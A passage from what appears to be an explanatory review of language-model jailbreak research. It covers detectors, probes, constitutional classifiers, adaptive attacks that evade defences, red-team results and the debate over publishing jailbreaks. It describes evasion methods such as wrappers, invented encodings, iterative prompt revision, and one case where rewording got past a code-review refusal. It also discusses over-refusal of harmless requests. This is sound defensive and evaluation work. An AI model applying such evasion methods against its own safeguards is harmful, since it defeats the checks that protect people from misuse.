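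The method needed enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. With only one week of initial labels and monthly retraining, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

The change may have been slow partly because of how the researchers built the data. About three quarters of the jailbreaks came from just 76 wrappers, so many of the wrappers appeared repeatedly. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it. In a real service, blocking a popular wrapper would give people a reason to change it.

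The team also tested the self-trained detector on a more sudden change, using two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those with meaningless strings and 10% of those from another automated method.

A second system, called active monitoring, did much better on these, catching 79% and 51%. It judges a prompt by its effect on the model rather than by its appearance. When a moderation tool flags the model's answer as harmful, another model separates the wrapper from the request. The system then tries the wrapper with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it classes the wrapper as a jailbreak.

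Active monitoring was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the main data. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks. Active monitoring also needs a harmful answer before it can start, so it is more useful for discovering new wrappers than for routine blocking. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also looks for new kinds of attack, but it monitors a whole stream of prompts for signs of a new source. This could alert a developer, but it wouldn't show whether any particular prompt was a successful jailbreak.

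### What a detector learns from its examples

Detectors fail on new prompts partly because they learn what the known ones look like. This is an easy way to score well because people copy so much of each other's text. When Piet and colleagues searched Shen and colleagues' collection for a few stock phrases, they found 318 likely universal jailbreaks, of which 223 were genuine. A detector could learn to recognize those phrases without learning anything about what the prompts do.

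Detectors that read a model's internal states might be less likely to make this mistake, because those states often reflect the harm in a jailbreak even when the model answers it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several such detectors on open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. These detectors, called probes, are simple classifiers trained on internal states. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless prompts.

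The probes were nearly always more than 98% accurate on new examples from the collections they were trained on. But they recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from other collections, even though these were plain requests with no wrapper to hide the harm.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar collections, mostly scoring above 95%. This suggested that the probes might be relying on wording too. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The probes classed 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests, the probes correctly classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so they had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful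 collections.

Individual words also caused errors. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

Some of this comes from a fault in the training data. If blunt questions appear only among the harmful examples, a probe can use bluntness to separate them from the harmless ones, and training doesn't push it to learn anything else. Adding harmless examples with the same phrasing would probably help, but it would do little to help a probe detect a kind of jailbreak missing from its examples.

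In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open models to predict which of the resulting prompts would succeed. When the test prompts used the same methods as the training prompts, the best probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two.

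The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often worse than guessing. The highest figures came from a model that had received no specific safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks depend on different features of a model's internal states. This fits the three patterns that Chua and colleagues found, although the jailbreaks could share a feature that these probes were too simple to detect.

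Unfamiliar requests seem to cause detectors less trouble than unfamiliar methods. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes an internal detector, FrameShield, that did about as well on harmful goals missing from its examples as on goals that were included. This is useful because nobody can list every harmful request in advance. But the new goals came in familiar kinds of wrapper, so the result doesn't show that the detector would work on a new kind.

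Adding examples of a missed attack is the obvious remedy, but it can make a detector worse at catching other attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) changed only the reference examples that some internal detectors use for comparison, and found that better coverage of one family of jailbreaks could make a detector catch fewer from others.

### Attackers can change a prompt cheaply

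A detector's training examples stay fixed until someone retrains it, while an attacker can respond to a block within seconds. Suppose a detector misses 5.5% of the altered versions of a wrapper, and each version is an independent try. An attacker would need about 18 versions on average to get one through, and 41 versions would give a 90% chance of at least one success. A language model can write that many in a few minutes. The developer then has to notice the version that worked, label it and retrain the detector.

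In some ways, this calculation makes evasion look easier than it is. Versions of the same wrapper tend to fail together, and a version that gets past the detector may no longer work on the model. A developer can also suspend an account after repeated blocks.

The strongest evidence comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed sets of known attacks or automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence. When attackers instead kept revising their prompts in response to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

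Four of the defences were detectors. Automated attacks got past three of them, including PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. These tests used prompt injections, and the attacking program had access to each detector's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come. A chatbot user normally sees only that a prompt has failed.

However, people succeeded with less information. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. In a selected set of cases that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in all cases and the search succeeded in 69%.

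Many of the successful prompts looked like ordinary business text, so a detector could not have blocked them without also blocking a lot of harmless material. A detector that reliably blocks strange text also gives attackers a reason to write plainly, and Chowdhury and colleagues' tests showed that plain wrappers can work well.

Training the model itself on known attacks did no better than adding a detector. The adaptive attack succeeded on every test request against one such defence, even though it had been designed for jailbreaks. Reading the model's internal states isn't a reliable solution either. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted their attack to a detector that does this and raised the attack success rate from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4%, though a replacement detector they designed held their best attack to 7%.

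Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their figures therefore don't predict how many real attempts would succeed. They also acknowledge that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. This is consistent with the low miss rates in Piet and colleagues' data, which mostly come from people copying popular wrappers. A detector can stop nearly all of those people and still fail against the few who write the wrappers.

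### The possible forms have no end

It is hard for a developer to train a detector on unusual prompt forms before anyone uses them, because the possible forms multiply quickly. If a prompt has ten features that can vary, such as its layout, spelling and persona, and each has five options, there are $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly 10 million. People can also invent features that the developer did not include.

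This would matter less if a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in a few odd forms also refused them in the rest. *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* tested this with eight invented languages, each a way of respelling English. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests in one language, mixing in ordinary examples so that it wouldn't refuse everything. They then tested it on harmful requests in all eight, and repeated the experiment with each language as the training language.

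Attacks succeeded 0% to 3% of the time in the language the model had been trained to refuse in, and 23% to 75% of the time in the others. The rate for each of the others hardly depended on which language was used in training. Attacks in one worked 68% to 75% of the time, and attacks in another worked 23% to 29% of the time. The paper doesn't report success rates before training, so training in one language may have lowered the rates in the others somewhat, but this benefit can't have depended much on which language was used.

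After the model had trained on one of the languages, they also made small changes to it, keeping the rule for respelling words but using different added characters. The attack success rate was 2% for the original and between 75% and 98% for four variants. The model had apparently learned to refuse prompts with a particular pattern of characters, without learning the rule behind it.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the researchers say answers in invented languages often contained made-up information, so some successful jailbreaks may have been useless to an attacker. They trained on only one language at a time, and a model trained on all eight together might have been more likely to refuse in a ninth. The experiment tested a model's own refusals, but a separate detector that learns from examples could fail in the same way.

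The result is a clear case of mismatched generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense training carried over to new requests in the same form. The invented languages required the model to recognise a new form, and it mostly failed.

Broader training also tends to make a system more cautious with harmless prompts, as the most thorough version of the past-tense training did. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this added caution as a general problem for detectors that learn from collected attacks, along with relying too heavily on the quirks of known prompts.

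Widely used filters can miss many jailbreaks, even ones that people have already written and shared. In tests for *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 54.0% of a collection of real-world jailbreaks, OpenAI's moderation tool detected 49.2%, and the paper's new system detected 87.5%. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's tool and 1.6% for the new system. Llama Guard 4 evidently missed many jailbreaks partly because it was set to block so little.

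### When a filter can't read what the model can

A filter usually has to check every prompt, so developers want it to use much less compute than the model it protects. As a result, it may be unable to decode some text that the model can.

However, a filter can sometimes block a message without interpreting it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes calculating the average number of characters per token. Tokenisers have long tokens for common words but split unfamiliar text into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple cipher takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token.

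The researchers applied five standard encodings to about 20,000 prompts. A threshold on this average separated plain from encoded prompts with more than 99% accuracy with each of four tokenisers. The check adds almost no computation, because a model must split the prompt into tokens anyway.

This detects encoding, though, not harm, so it would block a programmer who pasted in encoded data for a good reason and let through a DAN prompt in plain English. It would also do little against a code that replaces dangerous words with ordinary ones. Chinese and Arabic have different token patterns from English, so the researchers needed a second tokeniser to avoid mistaking them for encoded text.

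Filters that use little compute also face a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, a version of the claim in *Jailbroken* that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model.

Let $G$ be any source of harmless prompts that can produce a great variety of them. Let $F$ be a filter that runs much faster than the model. The people who build $F$ may test the model as much as they like beforehand, but the filter can't examine its internal workings in use. The theorem states that there is a model, and a second source of prompts $G'$, such that prompts from $G'$ can make the model produce harmful answers, but no such filter can tell them apart from prompts from $G$. If $F(x) = 1$ means that the filter blocks prompt $x$, then

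$$\Pr_{x \sim G'}[F(x) = 1] \approx \Pr_{x \sim G}[F(x) = 1].$$

The filter blocks harmful prompts from $G'$ about as often as it blocks harmless prompts from $G$. If its false positive rate is 1%, it catches about 1% of the harmful prompts. It can catch a larger share only by blocking about the same share of harmless ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set, fairly large amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several, but their security rests on unproven assumptions. The result also depends on the model having enough computing time to solve such a puzzle and the filter having too little.

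The researchers built a model specifically for the theorem, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a low-compute filtering method that would work for every possible model. It doesn't show that filters must fail on any model now in use, or that the strange prompts people write are related to such puzzles. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the protected model's internal states, as the newer constitutional classifiers do.

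The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. But such a filter would cost much more, and Ball and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. They also prove a result about filters that check answers. It applies even to a filter with more computing time than the model, but only where it is extremely hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. Many of the answers jailbreakers want, such as instructions for a known weapon, are much easier to judge.

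### Small error rates and large numbers

Detectors need very low error rates because nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5.5% would make

$$0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 9{,}990$$

wrongful blocks and let through

$$0.055 \times 1{,}000 = 55$$

jailbreaks. It would correctly block the other 945. Only about 9% of all the prompts it blocked would be jailbreaks, so a person reviewing the blocks would spend most of their time on innocent users.

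The 5.5% figure comes from the unchanged detector in Piet and colleagues' study, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. The table applies that detector's results from the last month of data to the same million prompts.

| False positive rate | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks let through |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 999 | 55 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 25 |

Moving to the looser setting would stop 30 more jailbreaks and block 8,991 more harmless prompts, or about 300 for each extra jailbreak. That could be worthwhile if the jailbreaks were likely to help someone make a biological weapon, but few developers would accept it if they only produced rude jokes.

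Developers may also misjudge the false positive rate before release, because the distribution of harmless prompts can shift too. Tehabsim and colleagues set an internal detector's threshold to block 5% of a collection of carefully written instructions. The detector wrongly blocked 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. At 27.2%, the service in the example would block about 272,000 harmless prompts instead of the expected 50,000 or so. Setting the threshold with real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to the target, but it also showed that some detectors missed most jailbreaks from certain families.

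Any of the 55 jailbreaks that get through could do more damage if someone shared it. If one is posted on a forum, it may account for many of the next million prompts. Retraining the detector on its own labels could then make the problem worse, because it would have labelled the copies as harmless and would be trained to repeat that mistake.

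## Whether broader defences hold against unfamiliar prompts

People can invent new wrappers faster than developers can collect them, but they have less freedom to vary the content they want from the model. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent can come in verse, in code or in the voice of a demon, but the answer is useless unless it contains the instructions. Some researchers are optimistic mainly because a defence that recognises those instructions could work even against a new wrapper.

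Defences could also target a model's internal states. Chua and colleagues found that models often recognise harm as they write it, even if they missed it in the prompt. If a defence could reliably turn that recognition into a refusal, the wording of the prompt would matter much less.

Neither checking a model's answers nor monitoring its internal states is certain to stop these jailbreaks. Attackers can disguise answers as well as prompts, and some can search for prompts that produce harmless-looking internal states.

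### How constitutional classifiers are built

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the most heavily tested defences of this kind. They start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block advice on purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of school chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Sharma, Tong and colleagues turned the rules into training examples. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests covering each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then made many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it, putting it inside known jailbreaks and combining these changes. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak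 techniques. To keep the classifiers from blocking too much, they added a large amount of harmless text from other sources.

They used this data to train the separate prompt and answer classifiers. The prompt classifier also looks for attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable on its own. After each token of the answer, the answer classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer at the first token where

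$$p_t > \tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the blocking threshold. A user may therefore see the harmless beginning of an answer before it stops.

These classifiers learn partly from known jailbreaks, as ordinary detectors do, but their training data includes the same harmful content in many disguises. It also includes disguised harmless content, so the classifiers can't do well just by learning how harmful examples are worded, as the probes that Wang and colleagues tested could. When Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of disguise to the training data, the classifiers generally caught more attacks.

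### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype defence by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

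Many of the best attempts exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. Some people reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points for their length. None of the successful attempts used well-known universal jailbreaks such as Pliny's "God-Mode". One report seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

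The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was too strict for real use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

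The 95% is good evidence that the classifiers can handle some unfamiliar wrappers. However, the researchers assembled those attempts in advance, and the human attackers targeted the much stricter prototype. The two results therefore don't show that a system with few false positives can withstand thousands of hours of human attack.

Cunningham and colleagues later had people test more practical systems. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, judged by the same half-detail standard. The table compares four designs and gives their running costs relative to the oldest.

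| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Running cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal-state check, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

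People found 13 high-risk jailbreaks against the oldest design. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. In 1,736 hours of attacks on the newest design, people found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. It didn't get all eight questions answered, but it would count as universal by the majority standard that Cunningham and colleagues give elsewhere in their paper.

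The newest design is probably harder to break than the oldest, but the evidence for this is weaker than it may look from the table. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%. The fall in cost is much clearer. If the oldest design in the table costs about as much to run as the practical version from 2025, the newest adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

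It costs so little because the first check uses internal states that the model has already computed, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the separate classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{internal}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Higher scores mean more likely harm. If the internal check gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2, so a strong internal signal can outweigh a low classifier score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two checks make fairly different mistakes, so a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

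### Training on harmful requests with no disguise

Constitutional classifiers still need many examples of disguised requests. A defence that stopped jailbreaks after training only on plain harmful requests would be stronger evidence that defenders can ignore the disguise. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a defence on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

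Their method leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and adjusts about a fifth of its attention heads as it reads the prompt. Each selected head's output $o$ becomes

$$\hat{o} = \alpha\, o,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0.2 and 5 that depends on what the head is currently looking for in the text. Training chooses the heads and learns how to set $\alpha$ for each of them. A head that helps the model refuse might get a higher value on a harmful prompt, and one that helps it comply might get a lower value.

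In one experiment, the researchers trained the method on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. It then rejected 96.44% of more than 2,000 harmful test prompts of nine kinds, including plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and several kinds of computed string. The table compares this rate with that of the undefended models, averaged across all five.

| Result | No defence | AttentionSwitch |
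|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts rejected, all nine kinds | 71.2% | 96.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks rejected | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Ordinary harmless requests answered | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words refused | 8.6% | 10.3% |

The training examples contained no wrappers, so the method can't have taught the model to recognise them. This fits the view that a jailbroken model often recognises harm but fails to refuse, because strengthening the link between recognition and refusal should help against many wrappers at once. It is harder to reconcile with a strict training-gap view, in which a model needs separate training for every form of text.

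The last row matters because a model that refuses everything would also reject every attack. After standard fine-tuning on 30 examples, half of them a mixture of plain and disguised attacks, the models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests.

The undefended models rejected 71% of the harmful prompts, so many of the attacks were weak. Obidov and colleagues also tried attacks that adapted to the defended model. The method rejected 85.2% of these on average, while the undefended models rejected 59.2%. About one in seven adaptive attacks still worked, and on one model more than a quarter did.

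*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also wasn't trained on jailbreaks. It follows a prompt through the model's layers and checks which other prompts have similar internal states at each layer. A harmless prompt tends to stay near other harmless prompts, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful ones and move towards harmless ones. The detector learns the usual path of harmless prompts and flags any prompt that departs from it.

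On a small Llama 2 model, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. On a small Vicuna model, it caught 85% even when attackers knew how it worked and optimised against it. An older detector that measured similarity to a refusal direction caught almost none of the attacks in a similar test. But a 5% false positive rate is far too high for real use, so the newer detector would need another check behind it.

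*Steering Beyond the Support* aims to train a defence against attacks that nobody has seen yet. It simulates the internal states of a jailbroken model without using information about any jailbreak strategy.

### Learning a new attack from one example

A developer can also accept that some new jailbreaks will work at first and try to block each one quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with only a few examples of each attack.

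Researchers gave a defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each example, a language model described the strategy and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a prompt classifier on these attacks and on ordinary harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless prompts as before.

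Training a classifier on generated variations of a new jailbreak cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over three models of the time. For altered versions, such as those with misspellings or a different code, the cut was 93.6%. The average success rate after training was about 12% without the generated attacks, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used as many as possible. Training on many variations of a new jailbreak therefore seems to improve a classifier much more than repeating the one example.

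The method is promising against copied jailbreaks, but Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions before training the defence, so they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. They also assume that the developer can identify harmful answers after users have received them. That delay may be acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of help, but not if a single answer could do serious damage.

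Rapid response also depends on the developer controlling the model. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded. Someone could also run such a copy without any separate classifier.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of skills from earlier ones. If so, defenders could eventually get ahead without examples of every possible prompt, by training a defence on the basic skills and enough combinations of them to handle the rest.

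Defenders would still need a defence that generalises, because even 60 skills make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. The idea also depends on how broadly researchers define a skill. "Disguise the request" would cover nearly every strange prompt, but that label wouldn't help a classifier detect a harmful request in a new code it can't decode. Similarly, training a model on one invented language did little to help it handle the others, although all of them respell English.

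### What FAR.AI's test measured

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested how well leading models resist new combinations of known jailbreak techniques. It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built software to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, in five areas including biological weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI applied its three-quarters standard for a universal jailbreak to each area separately.

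| Universal jailbreaks found | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The difference between models is far too large to be luck, and the zeros show that existing safeguards can stop a wide range of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says costs vary more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI attributes the better results to several independent layers of protection, all of which an attack would have to get past.

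With half as many attempts, experts found about six times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok, and 13 times as many on Gemini. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, adds that the expert-guided jailbreaks worked across more kinds of harm. Gleave attributes this to people being better than automated search at recognising patterns that will generalise. If he is right, automated testing alone could make a model look safer than it is.

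Similar attacks could also succeed occasionally, even though none of the 1,500 attempts did. If a proportion $q$ of similar attacks worked, the chance of finding none would be $(1-q)^{1500}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.2%, so the result is compatible with a success rate a little below 0.2%. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tried 10,000 independent attacks would find about ten that worked. The calculation treats the attacks as a random sample, which the expert-guided ones were not.

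A larger limitation is that every technique was already public, so developers could have trained on each one even if they had never seen those particular combinations. The test is therefore better evidence that a defence can handle combinations of known techniques than that it can handle a new technique. FAR.AI left out more complex and resource-intensive attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and describes its standard as a minimum. It also did not measure how useful the answers would be to a real attacker.

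FAR.AI is independent of the companies, but it had worked with some of them before. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for attacking versions of their classifiers. Anthropic may therefore already have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI's techniques would have exposed, though this doesn't make the results unreliable.

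### What determined experts can still do

The sceptics' best evidence comes from people with more skill, time or tools than a standard test allows. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in their paid programme got the third design in the table to answer all eight questions in full. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the programme's results had made that system look stronger than it was.

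Official testing has also found that stronger defences delay attackers without stopping them completely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given soon after the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5, Davies reported that the institute had found jailbreaks for every leading system it examined. The time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Many people would give up before then, and a developer would have more time to notice repeated attacks, but a well-funded group could still spend several hours on one.

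Davies credited the improvement to work on safeguards, and found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. This fits the FAR.AI results, in which models released at around the same time differed enormously.

More recent results still show weaknesses. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that draws on more than 23,000 people who attack models. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the kind of harm developers have worked hardest to prevent, weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

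Gleave, who has worked on attacks and defences for a decade, has nonetheless become more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution describes Gleave as fairly pessimistic about defences until recently. Optimists and pessimists can accept the same results if the optimists are asking whether jailbreaks have become much harder and the pessimists are asking whether they have become impossible.

### Harms left out and users turned away

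A defence that recognises harmful content must be designed to detect particular kinds of content. The human tests of constitutional classifiers covered only weapons of mass destruction, and the 95% result covered only chemical weapons. Davies reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. Vals AI saw no classifier blocks in its tests on military targets. An Anthropic classifier may be excellent at blocking instructions for a nerve agent but do nothing to block a request for help with fraud.

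Developers have good reason to start with the most dangerous subjects. Few ordinary users need detailed help with biological weapons, so blocking it inconveniences relatively few people. Many more have legitimate questions about security flaws, drugs or violence, so extending the same defences to those subjects would probably block many more harmless requests.

Even for weapons, the average false positive rate doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a check on the model's internal state flagged harmless science questions more often than a separate classifier did. A chemist could therefore have harmless questions blocked much more often than the average user.

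A dispute in June 2026 involved both missed harm and unnecessary refusals. The US government had restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of a possible jailbreak. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who had read the government's report. She said Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. The testers then took several manual steps to turn the result into test scripts.

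Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak, while Moussouris considered it normal defensive work. If the concern was justified, a plain rewording got past the safeguard; otherwise, the original refusal turned away someone trying to make software safer. In computer security, content can be a poor guide to harm because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

### What evidence would decide between them

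The fairest test would use techniques that didn't exist when the developer finished the defence. Researchers could save a fixed copy of the defence, collect techniques that people invent over the next six months, and compare their success rate with that of older techniques:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{new}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{old}}.$$

If older techniques worked 1% of the time and new ones 2%, that would be strong evidence that the defence generalises. If new ones worked 40% of the time, the defence would mostly have learned to block the older ones. A fair comparison would need similar effort behind both groups of attacks, because people might put more work into the new ones.

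Researchers should also let experts adapt their attacks and use automated tools, and record how long each successful attack takes. Surviving a few hundred hours of casual attempts would be weak evidence that a defence could withstand a skilled team. They should report results separately for each kind of harm, and for the model with and without its classifiers.

The same test should include harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* is a useful example because it pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written attacks with a similar harmless prompt. Its ranking shows both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, so a model can't do well on both just by refusing more. Scientists and security workers should also test the defence on their everyday work, since an average over all users would hide problems that mainly affect them.

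Successful jailbreaks should count according to how much they help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The system scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to use and to find. It focuses on cyberattacks, and the group is taking comments until 21 December 2026. With ratings like these, one jailbreak that gives expert-level help would count for more than a hundred that produce information anyone can look up.

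Researchers would need to repeat the test with newly invented techniques each time, because developers can train on the old ones once the results are public.

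## Whether publishing jailbreaks helps or harms

Once a jailbreak is public, developers can train against it, but anyone else can use it until the developers do. People who publish jailbreaks argue that exposure eventually makes models safer. Critics answer that publishing gives a working method to people who could never have found one. Others think publishing makes little difference, because a criminal can use a model with no safeguards.

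### Why people publish and why others object

Pliny is the best-known defender of publishing jailbreaks. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), Pliny wants people to understand the risks before malicious actors exploit them. Citing Time magazine, the article adds that Pliny began posting techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. On this account, Pliny publishes partly to get companies to respond.

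Private reports of jailbreaks sometimes get no substantive response. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, sent xAI a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may have a reason to ignore such reports, since a record of known risks could help someone who later sues it. They offer no direct evidence that xAI reasoned this way.

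They also say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Users and governments may therefore never learn that a model was vulnerable.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave still oppose posting powerful jailbreaks on social media, because criminals could extract dangerous information before the developer reacts. Copying a jailbreak doesn't require the patience and skill needed to find one. Published techniques can also stay useful for a long time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the building blocks of some jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them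 in about 15 minutes. Critics can take this as proof that publication helps attackers. Defenders of publication can reply that some developers had not fixed well-known weaknesses, and that the public ought to know which ones.

The argument that publication matters little is based on those differences between models. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Knight, who writes the AI Lab newsletter, that any major misuse in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. Some criminals already pay for such systems. In August 2026 the security company Sophos found a hacking forum advertisement for an AI service, priced from $35 a month, that promised to answer without moral restrictions. Its customers would not need a jailbreak that a developer could patch. According to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*,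 Sophos asked the service for a simple piece of malware and received source code, which the researchers did not run. They suspected, with low confidence, that the service was built on Alibaba's open model Qwen.

But this argument applies only to help that an unrestricted model can also give. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in Fable 5, the public version of the same model, would give criminals help they couldn't get from a weaker model.

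### Pliny's claims in 2026

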